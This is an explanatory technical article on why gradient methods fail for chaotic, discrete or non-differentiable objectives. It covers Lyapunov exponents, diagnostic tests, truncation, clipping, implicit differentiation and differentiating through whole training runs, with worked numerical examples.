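# Optimising when gradients fail: chaotic, discrete and non-differentiable objectives in AI design

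## What gradient methods need from an objective

Gradient descent trains almost all modern AI models. It starts from an objective, a single number to make larger or smaller, such as a loss (a measure of a model's error), a reward or a benchmark score. The objective depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient is the list of the objective's slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when only that parameter changes slightly. To make the objective smaller, a descent step moves every parameter against its slope, by an amount equal to the slope times a number called the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

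*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) uses the function y = ln(a) + a·b − sin(b) at the point a = 2, b = 5, where y is 11.652. The slope in a is 5.5 and the slope in b is about 1.72. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent subtracts 0.55 from a and 0.17 from b, and y drops to about 8.37. The slopes alone predict 8.33, and the small difference arises because the slopes change along the way. With a step size of 0.5, the same exact gradient takes a to −0.75, where ln(a) is undefined.

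### One backward pass yields every slope

The obvious way to find the slopes is to nudge each parameter in turn, rerun the computation and see how the result changes. As Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, this takes n + 1 runs for n parameters and gives only an approximate answer, because rounding error swamps the effect of small nudges and curvature distorts the effect of large ones. For a model with a billion parameters, a single descent step would take a billion and one runs.

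Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. For f(a, b) = ln a + ab − sin b at a = 2 and b = 5, the forward run breaks the function into elementary operations and stores every intermediate value: ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10, sin 5 = −0.959 and the output, 11.652. The backward pass then works from the output to the inputs, multiplying by the slope of each operation (the chain rule). Parameter b contributes 2, the value of a, through the product and −cos 5 = −0.284 through the sine, so its derivative is 1.716. Parameter a contributes 5 through the product and 1/2 through the logarithm, so its derivative is 5.5. The backward pass crosses each link in the computation once, however many parameters there are, so it takes a fixed multiple of the forward run's compute.

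Specialists call this the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces it to a 1982 observation by Phil Wolfe. Gasnikov and colleagues credit the general theorem to Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in 1984. The size of the multiple depends on what is counted. For polynomials, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a bound of 5 on the number of operations. Baydin and colleagues give a general bound of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3. In their timings on a formula from physics, backpropagation took about twice as long as the formula itself with either 8 or 50 variables. Nudging took 6.9 times as long with 8 variables and 28.6 times as long with 50, and the ratio was still rising.

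Gradients can be computed correctly without anyone knowing what a given parameter does, so developers can improve a model without understanding it. Claims that AI can keep improving this way therefore depend on which objectives have usable gradients, and on how practical trial and error is for the rest.

The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward run, so memory use grows with the number of operations, unless the program keeps only some of the values and recomputes the rest (checkpointing). This becomes a serious problem when the computation is very long. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) differentiate through entire training runs, and note that the naive method would have to store terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

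### An exact gradient and a useful one

Backpropagation computes gradients exactly, up to rounding error, but Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that an exact gradient can still be of no help to an optimiser. A useful gradient must meet four conditions, and exactness does not guarantee the last three.

Gradient methods need the gradient to exist, and strictly speaking it does not exist at a kink. Neural networks are full of kinks. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so it has no single slope at zero. Kinks do little harm in practice. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the cheap gradient principle to programs that contain them, and Gasnikov and colleagues report that the values backpropagation returns at kinks are enough to prove that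 stochastic gradient descent converges. The one danger is assigning slopes at a kink inconsistently. The function |t| − |t| is always zero, but a program that assigned slope 1 to the first term at t = 0 and slope −1 to the second would report a slope of 2.

An optimiser also needs gradient estimates without enormous noise. Most objectives in AI are averages over random data or random events, so training estimates the gradient from a sample. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, which is tolerable when the noise is modest. Metz and colleagues show how the noise can grow, using a shallow bowl with a ripple 0.1 high, 0.1·sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, averaged over small random shifts of x. As the frequency w rises, the variance of the pathwise gradient (the kind that backpropagation through samples produces) keeps growing, while the variance of an estimate that uses only the function's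 values stays the same. The pathwise variance grows because the ripple gets steeper. At w = 100 the ripple's slope reaches 3.2, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is 0.1, so the exact gradient there comes almost entirely from the ripple.

The gradient must also stay accurate over a step of useful size. Optimisation theory measures this with β, the maximum rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Engstrom and colleagues quote the standard guarantee that a descent step of size 1/β lowers the objective by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β. When β is large, this guarantee covers only tiny steps. For the rippled bowl at w = 100, β is about 101, so a guaranteed step moves x by at most 0.03, while the bottom of the bowl is 5 away. The descent settles in one of the ripple's troughs long before it gets there.

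Finally, following the gradient has to lead to a good solution. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the objective is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the gradient increases the transfer at each step until the ball misses the bar and the score collapses. The gradient was correct at every step along the way, but it measured only the local slope, which did not reflect the drop further away.

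### Where gradients fail

Failures of these conditions fall into five kinds, which recur all over AI design.

| Failure | An everyday case | What backpropagation returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding slopes | Tuning a robot's controller through a long simulation | Enormous numbers, or infinity |
| Vanishing slopes | A reward that the robot earns only by finishing its task | Zeros, or numbers with almost no information in them |
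| Jumps | A thrown ball that either clears a wall or hits it | The slope on one side, with no trace of the jump |
| Discrete choices | Which type of layer to put in a network | Nothing, since no settings lie between two types |
| Scores from outside | Whether a generated program passes its tests | Nothing, since the chain of operations breaks off before the score |

Long computations can make gradients explode. The backward pass through a simulation multiplies together one Jacobian (a table of slopes) per time step, and in a chaotic system the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step magnified a small change by 10 per cent, 400 steps would magnify it about 4 × 10¹⁶ times. Metz and colleagues tried to train a controller for a simulated four-legged robot by backpropagating through 400 steps, and found no useful controller despite an extensive search over training settings.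 Training a model also repeats one step many times, so gradients taken through a training run can explode too. When Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients of a trained model's performance with respect to its training settings, using standard training routines, the values were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

The same multiplication can shrink the slopes instead. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ after 400 steps. Other landscapes are flat from the start. If a robot scores nothing until it finishes, small changes to its controller also score nothing. Slopes can also be nonzero and yet carry almost no information about the goal. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions in a d-bit string was odd or even. The network was large enough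 to represent the solution for every possible subset, but at around d = 30 it made no progress beyond guessing in any reasonable time. They explain this by showing that, at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the 2ᵈ possible subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At d = 30 the divisor exceeds a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one.

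Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no choice of architecture avoids this difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) accepts the bound but questions the conclusion. The right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs, and the paper suggests that gradient descent itself could succeed from a carefully constructed starting point. This objection matters more for theory than for practice, since anyone who trains an ordinary network from an ordinary random start should still expect training to stall.

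A jump in the objective can make a gradient estimate wrong without making it noisy. Suh and colleagues take a step function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and add random noise to its input. The average over the noise rises smoothly, so it has a nonzero slope. But every individual sample lands on a flat part of the function, where the slope is exactly zero. The average of the sampled slopes is therefore zero, which is wrong, and their variance is also zero, so anyone who checked only for noise would conclude that the estimate was excellent.

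Simulators often replace a jump with a steep ramp, which makes the gradient correct in principle. Suh and colleagues show that gradient estimates from samples can still be far off, because nearly all samples miss the ramp and give a gradient of zero, while the rare one that hits it gives a huge gradient. They illustrate this with a quantity that is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. If p is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time.

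Score-function estimates use only the objective's values, so they avoid this bias, but they reintroduce the noise. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that uses these estimates to detect jumps. They found that it needed separate tuning for each task and a great many samples.

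Discrete choices are difficult for gradient methods because the inputs cannot change by small amounts. A network's layer may be a convolution (which combines neighbouring inputs) or an attention layer (which weighs all inputs against one another), with no small step from one towards the other. Choosing training data is also discrete, since an example is either in the set or out of it, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that n candidate examples allow 2ⁿ different training sets. They use a relaxation, a continuous stand-in for the choice, in which they give each example an adjustable weight and differentiate with respect to the weights. The resulting gradient is exact for the stand-in, but only training on the chosen data can show whether it is a useful guide to the real choice.

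When a score comes from outside the computation, no gradient is available. The cheap gradient principle covers programs built from elementary operations whose derivatives are easy to compute. Gasnikov and colleagues list cases it doesn't cover: physical measurements, runs of third-party simulation packages, and auxiliary problems that a solver handles only to a set accuracy. The equivalents in AI design are a test suite, a human rater or a benchmark that runs on someone else's servers. These scores are usually inexact, and making them more accurate takes more time or money. For example, a benchmark needs more questions to distinguish two similar models. The optimiser therefore has to limit the number of evaluations multiplied by the time or money each one takes at the chosen accuracy, and a few accurate evaluations may work better or worse than many rough ones.

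One objective can fail in several of these ways at once. Even if someone rewrote a test suite as a differentiable program, so that backpropagation could run through it, each test would still either pass or fail. The score would therefore change only in steps, and its gradient would be exactly zero almost everywhere.

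## Testing whether a long computation has a usable gradient

Simulations, training runs and recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) all have the same form. They keep a state s, such as a robot's position and speed or a model's weights, and update it with one step that repeats many times:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable settings. Suppose the objective L depends on the state after the last step, T. A small change in θ alters the state at every step k, and each later step passes that alteration on, multiplied by its Jacobian J(t), the table of slopes of s(t) with respect to s(t−1). The gradient adds up these contributions:

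dL/dθ = ∂L/∂s(T) · Σ [ J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(k+1) ] · ∂s(k)/∂θ, summed over k = 1 to T

The last factor includes only the direct effect of θ within step k. With three steps, the sum has the terms J(3)·J(2)·∂s(1)/∂θ, J(3)·∂s(2)/∂θ and ∂s(3)/∂θ. If the objective adds up a score from every step, each score has its own sum of this kind.

The gradient's behaviour depends on the long products of Jacobians. In the one-number system s(t+1) = a·s(t) + θ, the Jacobian is always a, and the gradient of the final state with respect to θ after T steps is 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1). For 100 steps and a = 1.1, this is about 138,000. For a = 0.9 it is about 10, but the first 50 steps contribute only about 0.05 to that total, so the gradient is a reasonable size but contains almost no information about the early part of the run.

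When the state has many numbers, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian take the place of a. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches a change in one particular direction. If every step had the same Jacobian, the gradient would explode if any eigenvalue were above 1 in size, and the long products would vanish if all were below 1. Real Jacobians differ from step to step, and Metz and colleagues derive the rule for that case by assuming that the stretched directions change slowly. Without that assumption, the rule can fail. Suppose odd steps turn the state (x, y) into (2y, 0) and even steps turn it into (0, 2x). Each step's Jacobian has only zero eigenvalues, yet alternating the steps doubles the surviving number every time.

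### The Lyapunov exponent

A more reliable measure is the growth rate of the whole product. The maximum Lyapunov exponent, as Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, define it, is

λ = lim (1/T) · ln ‖J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(2)‖ as T grows without limit

where the double bars mean the largest factor by which the product can stretch any change. Small changes grow roughly like e^(λt) when λ is positive and die away when it is negative. A value of ln 2, about 0.69, means doubling at every step. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its state stays within bounds without settling into a cycle. In practice the limit is out of reach, so engineers compute the same expression for a finite run.

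The exponent determines how many steps the gradient stays usable for, given a tolerance for error. If gradients grow by 10 per cent per step, the exponent is about 0.095 and they become ten times larger after about 24 steps. Someone who can tolerate gradients ten times too large can therefore backpropagate through 24 steps, but not 400.

The logistic map, x → r·x·(1−x), shows both kinds of behaviour. Its state is one number between 0 and 1, and its Jacobian is the slope r·(1−2x). At r = 4, a run starting from x = 0.2 has slopes of 2.4, −1.12, −3.37, 1.69 and −2.58 over its first five steps, and their product has a magnitude of about 39. Over a long run, this magnitude doubles per step on average, so λ = ln 2, and after 50 steps the sensitivity to the starting value is around 10¹⁵.

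This gradient is correct but useless. Since x never leaves the range from 0 to 1, a slope of 10¹⁵ can hold only over a distance of about 10⁻¹⁵. The graph of the fiftieth value against the starting value has 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) humps, and any descent step of ordinary size lands on an unrelated hump. Rounding errors in double-precision arithmetic are around 10⁻¹⁶, so after about 50 iterations they alone are enough to change the result completely.

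At r = 2.5 the logistic map settles at x = 0.6, where its slope is −0.5. Sensitivity to the starting value therefore halves at each step and is about 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 steps. The gradient with respect to r is still usable. The map settles at 1 − 1/r, whose derivative with respect to r is 1/r² = 0.16. The sum of Jacobian products gives the same answer. Each step contributes x(1 − x) = 0.24, which is multiplied by −0.5 at every later step, so the total is 0.24 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − …) = 0.16. Vanishing products are harmful only when the objective depends on steps far in the past.

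### Plotting the objective

The simplest test is to fix all the random seeds and plot the objective at, say, 100 points along a random direction in parameter space, for several unroll lengths. This requires no gradients. If the curve stays smooth as the unroll gets longer, the gradient is probably usable. In a chaotic system, the curve is smooth for short unrolls and becomes jagged for long ones. The plot should span a few typical descent steps, because wiggles matter when they are narrower than a step.

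This takes 100 forward runs. If the objective is a running total, one run to the longest length also gives the values for all the shorter ones. Testing only one direction can be misleading, though. Metz and colleagues, working on learned optimizers, found that many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and they picked one starting point and direction out of 10 to illustrate the instability.

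A second curve, averaged over many seeds, is also worth drawing. For Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, single-seed curves became highly sensitive to the controller's parameters as the simulation got longer, but averaging over seeds made the curve much smoother. When this happens, the objective itself is fine to optimise, and the difficulty is in backpropagating through individual runs. If the averaged curve is also jagged, a different gradient estimator will not be enough.

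### Measuring the variance of the gradient

The next test is to backpropagate through the computation with many different seeds, calculate the variance of the resulting gradients, and plot the variance on a logarithmic scale against the unroll length. A roughly level line means that the gradient is usable. A straight line sloping upwards means that the variance grows exponentially with the unroll length. A system with no randomness of its own can be tested by adding small random changes to the parameters.

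Each gradient takes as much computing as a few forward runs, so computing gradients for 100 seeds takes the equivalent of several hundred runs. Averaging the noise away would take far more. If the typical gradient doubles in size with every step, each additional step requires four times as many samples for the same accuracy. At 10 per cent growth per step over 400 steps, around 10³³ samples are needed.

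Metz and colleagues found exponential growth of this kind on Ant, even though the averaged objective looked smooth. The growth depended heavily on the parameter values they tested, so testing one set of values isn't enough.

Their disk-packing experiment shows how much the starting state matters. They simulated disks of two sizes in a box, the larger with diameter 1 and the smaller with an adjustable diameter D. They used an optimiser to move the disks for up to 256 steps to reduce the energy of the packing, then differentiated the final energy with respect to D. From random starting positions, small changes led to quite different packings. The energy averaged over seeds varied smoothly with D, but the variance of the gradient rose quickly with the number of steps, and fastest when the small disks were smallest. Earlier work had tuned D by differentiating through the same kind of optimisation,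 but it had started close to a stable packing, where small changes in position lead back to the same final arrangement. Whether a simulator can be usefully differentiated therefore depends on the starting state, and success from a convenient one is weak evidence about others.

### Inspecting the Jacobians

If the plots show that a gradient is unusable, the Jacobians show why. This test finds the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each step, and of the running product of all the Jacobians so far. The largest eigenvalue of the product stays near 1 when the gradient is usable, and rises along a straight line on a logarithmic scale when it isn't.

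Metz and colleagues compared two controllers for Ant, one with ordinary random initial weights and one with the same weights multiplied by 0.01. With the ordinary weights, many eigenvalues of the single-step Jacobians were larger than 1, and both the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobians' product and the gradient grew exponentially. With the scaled weights, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the product grew little or not at all. Metz and colleagues chose the factor of 0.01 because it stopped the explosion, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but does not test a prediction. Scaling the weights also does little to solve the problem, because a controller with such small weights sends almost the same signal to the motors whatever the robot is doing, and it has to move away from that behaviour to learn anything.

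Metz and colleagues note that stable regions are often not the interesting ones, and that optimisation generally moves a system towards instability. Even when recurrent networks are initialised with eigenvalues near 1, their Jacobians change during training and the gradients eventually vanish or explode. Conversely, *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a neural network learning to imitate a physical system can behave chaotically early in training even if the system itself is not chaotic. A test at initialisation therefore applies only to that stage, and it makes sense to repeat it during training.

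A full Jacobian for a state of n numbers has n² entries and takes about n backward passes through a single step. This is practical for a robot whose state has a few hundred numbers, but for a model with a billion weights the Jacobian would have 10¹⁸ entries. A method that needs less computation is to run two copies of the computation from almost identical starting states and track the distance d between them. The largest exponent is then approximately (1/τ) · ln(d(τ)/d(0)) over a run of τ steps. The measurement has to stop before the distance levels off, which happens once the copies are as far apart as the system allows. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) provides an algorithm that computes all the exponents for recurrent networks in standard deep-learning software.

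### Failures the tests do not detect

All three tests check for exploding gradients, so a computation can pass them and still have a useless gradient. If the objective is flat, as with a reward given only for a finished task, the plot is smooth, the variance is tiny and no eigenvalue is large. Checking how much the objective changes across the plot, as well as how smoothly, reveals this problem.

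Jumps, such as those caused by contacts between objects in a simulator, are harder to notice. The variance test can miss them, as it does with Suh and colleagues' step function, and the Jacobians on either side of the jump are ordinary. One useful check is to compare the average backpropagated gradient with the slope of the seed-averaged curve from the plot. If the two disagree by more than the sampling error, the gradient is biased.

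A gradient can also be wrong because the computation hasn't run for long enough, even when it is completely stable. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Curse of Unrolling* for gradient descent on quadratic (bowl-shaped) objectives. They estimated the derivative of the solution with respect to a setting θ by differentiating through the descent steps. The distance to the solution shrinks at every step, but the error in the derivative can grow at first. At the step size that gives the fastest worst-case convergence, the main term in their bound on that error is ((1−κ)/(1+κ))^(t−1) · (2t−1) times the initial error, where t is the number of steps and κ is the ratio of the smallest curvature to the largest. For κ = 0.01, this term peaks after about 50 steps at 37 times its initial value.

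A plot of the objective would show steady improvement throughout. Scieur and colleagues prove that, if a second term is zero, a step size below √2 divided by the largest curvature avoids the temporary increase but makes later convergence slower. Their proofs cover only quadratic objectives with some further restrictions, though they report evidence that one of these may be unnecessary.

### From recurrent networks to training itself

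Researchers first studied these problems closely in recurrent networks. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that if a network stores information robustly, its gradients must vanish over long spans. In 2013 Razvan Pascanu and colleagues analysed exploding gradients and proposed limiting the gradient's length. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) quantified the link to chaos by using a network's Lyapunov exponents to estimate the longest span over which it can be trained.

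Mikhaeil and colleagues then proved that the link is unavoidable for the main types of recurrent network. Gradients remain bounded if a network settles to a stable point or cycle, but if it is chaotic, they diverge for almost every starting state that leads to the chaotic behaviour. Architectures that guarantee bounded gradients rule out chaos, so they cannot reproduce chaotic data such as weather or turbulence. An engineer building a language model can avoid the problem by changing the network, but one modelling a chaotic process cannot.

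Training a network also repeats a step, with the weights as the state. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the Jacobian multiplies a change in the weights along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. Changes therefore grow where the curvature is negative or greater than 2/η. Recent work has studied whether this growth makes training chaotic, and the answer depends on the learning rate and the stage of training.

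Training can be chaotic when the learning rate is large. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using the whole dataset at each step to avoid random noise. They made copies of the network with every weight shifted by at most 10⁻⁸ and measured how far the copies drifted apart. At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data, nearly doubling on each pass (an average exponent of 0.68). Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove a similar sensitivity for a simpler problem, writing a number as the product of two vectors. Near the largest learning rate that still converges, starting points arbitrarily close together can end at solutions with arbitrarily large weights, or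 at a point that is not a solution. They saw similar behaviour in experiments on deeper networks.

Ordinary training, by contrast, seems to be sensitive to small changes mainly early on. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same data order and the same random choices, but altered one copy slightly. Changing a single weight at the start led the copies to different solutions, separated by a region of higher loss. The effect was much weaker for changes made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a sensitive early phase followed by a stable one. But Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between copies did not grow exponentially, so the early sensitivity is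 not chaos in the strict sense, and a Lyapunov exponent would summarise it poorly.

Single-step eigenvalues can also wrongly suggest that training will diverge. In a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports several curvatures 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, which correspond to growth of 10 to 28 per cent per step. Training did not diverge, because the curvature falls again when the oscillations become large. The paper is a single-author preprint with experiments run on a laptop, but its result agrees with earlier theory on why training hovers around the threshold.

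A smaller learning rate makes a training run more stable but may also make it slower. Jiménez-González and colleagues found that their network reached 90 per cent accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly all starting points had become sensitive to small changes. They did not test large models trained on random batches of data, but if the same holds there, the settings that train a model fastest would be among the worst for computing a gradient through its training.

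## Repairing the gradient

The simplest repairs to an unusable gradient change only the backward pass. More thorough ones change the system, the objective or the training routine until the gradient is usable. Each has a drawback, usually a less accurate gradient or a more restricted design.

### Truncation

Truncation cuts a long computation into pieces and differentiates each piece separately. The forward run stays the same, but the backward pass treats the state at the start of each piece as a constant. In a 400-step simulation cut into 20-step pieces, the backward pass never multiplies more than 20 Jacobians together. If gradients grow by 10 per cent per step, they grow at most about sevenfold. Memory use also falls, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values of only one piece at a time.

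The dropped products carried the influence of early steps on later results, so the truncated gradient is biased. The bias is small when influence fades quickly. In the one-number system s(t+1) = 0.9·s(t) + θ, the last 20 of 100 steps supply 8.8 of the total gradient of 10. The bias is serious when the benefit of an action comes late. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward now by shifting its weight and gains 3 units ten steps later. The true slope is +2, but a backward pass cut every 5 steps returns −1, and more samples do not correct the sign.

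When backpropagating through all 400 steps of the Ant simulation failed, Metz and colleagues tried truncation. They stopped the backward signal at regular intervals and trained controllers with many different interval lengths. Long intervals failed every time. Short intervals typically produced a robot that lunged a short distance and stayed on its feet. This fits the bias of truncation, since a backward pass that covers only a few steps gives no credit for preparing the next stride. Only a narrow range of lengths in between taught the robot to walk. The method gives no way to predict this range, so finding it takes a training run for each candidate length. Even then, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not differentiate through the simulator, easily beat every controller they had trained by doing so.

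Truncation has done much better on recurrent language models and fluid simulation, and its bias can be reduced. One way is to multiply the backward signal by a factor slightly below 1 at every step instead of cutting it off. A factor of 0.9 turns growth of 10 per cent per step into a decline of 1 per cent, but it also shrinks the gradient contribution of an effect 50 steps later to about half a per cent of its correct size. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead backpropagate through a few steps and add a learned estimate of later rewards, so the bias depends on how good that estimate is. Evolution strategies, which score randomly perturbed copies of the parameters, have truncated versions with no bias.

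### Clipping

Clipping rescales any gradient longer than a threshold to the threshold length and keeps its direction, so a gradient of length 10¹⁵ moves the parameters no further than one at the threshold. This works well when gradients are usually informative and only occasionally explode.

Clipping limits a gradient's size, so it does not help when the direction is meaningless too. After 50 steps of the chaotic logistic map, following a clipped gradient is little better than choosing at random between a step up and a step down. Clipping also introduces bias. Suppose 99 out of 100 runs give a slope of 1 and the last gives −200. The average slope is about −1, but clipping each slope to between −1 and 1 before averaging gives +0.98, which has the wrong sign. On the Ant task, Metz and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the clipping threshold and found no setting that worked.

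### Changing the system

Truncation and clipping limit the damage from exploding Jacobians but do not prevent the explosion. Designers who are free to change the system can instead keep its Jacobians well behaved.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network built for this purpose. It keeps a memory value c and updates it by the rule c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·u, where u is new content and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Along this path, the slope of c(t) with respect to c(t−1) is f. With f = 0.99, 37 per cent of the gradient remains after 100 steps, compared with less than 0.003 per cent with f = 0.9. An LSTM is much more robust than a plain recurrent network, but its gradients can still grow along other paths because the gates depend on earlier states.

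Very deep networks have the same problem from layer to layer, and residual connections address it. They add a layer's input to its output, x → x + g(x), so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves changes as they are, plus the Jacobian of g. In a network of 100 layers, if the slopes of g stay between -0.01 and 0.01, the layers together can magnify a change at most about 2.7 times or shrink it to about 0.37 of its size. Careful initialisation has a similar effect, but in recurrent networks it wears off during training.

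Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that a stable recurrent network cannot represent chaotic behaviour. This limitation hardly matters for a language model, but Metz and colleagues point out that it matters for a physics simulator, which is meant to simulate the real system and not a calmer one. Softening the contacts between simulated objects, for example, makes the gradient better behaved but changes the physics.

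Changing the objective is sometimes easier. Nudging, a technique from climate science, adds a penalty that keeps the simulated state close to a reference run, which slows the growth of the gradient. In materials design, properties such as stiffness depend on how steeply a material's energy rises around its resting arrangement. A designer can optimise that curvature directly instead of differentiating through a long simulation. This works only when the designer already knows which feature controls the property.

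### Implicit differentiation

Some long computations matter only for where they end up. A solver that repeats a step until its answer stops changing is an example, and its derivative does not need the route. Call the end point s*, so that s* = f(s*, θ). A small change in θ moves s* directly, through f, and also indirectly, because s* is itself an input to f:

ds*/dθ = J · ds*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and therefore ds*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

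Here J is the Jacobian at the end point and I is the identity. This method, implicit differentiation, needs no stored intermediate values from the run and no long products of Jacobians. For the logistic map at r = 2.5, J is −0.5 and ∂f/∂r is 0.24, so the derivative is 0.24/1.5 = 0.16, which matches the sum of Jacobian products.

The formula relies on the computation settling at a single point. At r = 4 the logistic map still has a fixed point at x = 0.75, where J is −2. The formula returns 0.1875/3 = 0.0625, which is small and is the correct slope for that point. But the map is chaotic at r = 4 and a typical run never settles there, so the slope is irrelevant to what the run does. Metz and colleagues therefore conclude that implicit differentiation does not resolve chaos in general.

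When a solver converges, implicit differentiation avoids the temporary growth in error that Scieur and colleagues found when differentiating through the solver's steps. Using a faster solver does not prevent this growth. In their analysis, the Chebyshev method, which has the best worst-case convergence on bowl-shaped objectives, reached about the same peak error as gradient descent, but sooner.

Training a model looks like another candidate, with the trained weights w* as the end point. If the gradient of the training loss L is zero there, the formula becomes

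dw*/dz = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇L)/∂z

where z is a training setting, such as the weight on one example, and H is the table of the loss's curvatures. Neural networks usually break the conditions. Training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network has many equally good minima, so H has no inverse and the final weights depend on the route. Settings that affect only the route are a particular problem. The learning rate doesn't appear in L at all, so the formula gives it a derivative of zero.

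### Differentiating through a whole training run

The alternative is to backpropagate through the training run, which gives the exact meta-gradient, the gradient of the trained model's performance with respect to its training settings. Engstrom and colleagues made this practical for much larger models than before with REPLAY, a method that solves the storage problem.

The backward pass visits the states of training (the weights plus the optimiser's running averages) from the last step to the first. Storing every state is impractical for a large model. With Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages per weight, each state of a billion-weight model takes about 12 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 10,000 steps would fill 120 terabytes. Storing nothing and retraining from the start to reach each state would take computation equal to about 5,000 training runs.

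REPLAY stores a few states and recomputes the rest. For 10,000 steps and a branching factor k of 10, it works like this:

1. Train once and save the state every 1,000 steps.
2. Go back to the start of the last stretch of 1,000 steps, rerun it and save every 100 steps.
3. Rerun the last 100 of those and save every 10 steps, then rerun the last 10 and save every step.
4. Differentiate through those 10 steps in reverse order, discard their states and move to the 10 before them.

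Each step runs four times to rebuild the states and once more when the backward pass reaches it. In general, T steps take about 1 + log_k(T) training runs, here five, and about k·log_k(T) stored states, here 40. Those 40 states take 480 gigabytes for the billion-weight model. A larger k needs fewer runs but more storage, so k = 100 needs three runs and 200 states. The backward pass through each step adds a further fixed multiple of that step's compute. The reruns must also reproduce the original states, so the data order and every random choice must stay the same.

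The formula does not depend on the number of settings, so five training runs yield the slope for one learning rate or for the weights of ten million training examples. Roboticists have since adopted the method in *GUILD* (2026), which estimates how much each recorded demonstration contributes to a robot's final performance. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies meta-gradients to tests of how much a model reveals about its training data.

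### Making training smooth

REPLAY makes exact meta-gradients practical to compute, but for standard training routines they are often infinite. Exploding products alone can cause this. A gradient that grows by 10 per cent per step exceeds the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about 3 × 10³⁸, after about 930 steps, which is a small part of most training runs.

Theory also provides little assurance that meta-gradients stay smooth over long training runs. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) derives an upper limit on β, the maximum rate at which the meta-gradient changes. The limit grows roughly like γ²ᴷ, where K is the number of training steps and γ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the learning rate. If γ is 1.1, 100 steps give a factor of about 2 × 10⁸. This is a worst case, and actual training routines may be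 far smoother.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a measure of smoothness, which they call metasmoothness, that doesn't require computing meta-gradients. Their test trains the model three times, with settings z, z + hv and z + 2hv, where v is a direction and h is a small distance. For each weight, the test compares the change from the first run to the second with the change from the second to the third. The weight counts +1 if both changes have the same sign, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over all weights, with more importance given to weights that moved further.

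A score of 1 means the second nudge pushed every weight in the same direction as the first, so a slope measured at z would still be a good guide at z + hv. A score near 0 means the two nudges had unrelated effects, so the slope is useless beyond a tiny distance. Because magnitudes affect the score only through the weighting, it can be used to compare networks of different sizes fairly. The score depends on h and v, so it makes sense to use a direction and distance similar to those of a real descent step.

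Engstrom and colleagues used this test to compare training routines and keep the smooth ones, much as network designers had earlier adopted residual connections because they made ordinary training easier. Training was smoother with wider networks, with a layer's values normalised before the nonlinearity instead of after it, and with the network's final output scaled down. Width probably helps because each weight in a wide network needs to move only a little to fit the data, so training responds more proportionally to small changes.

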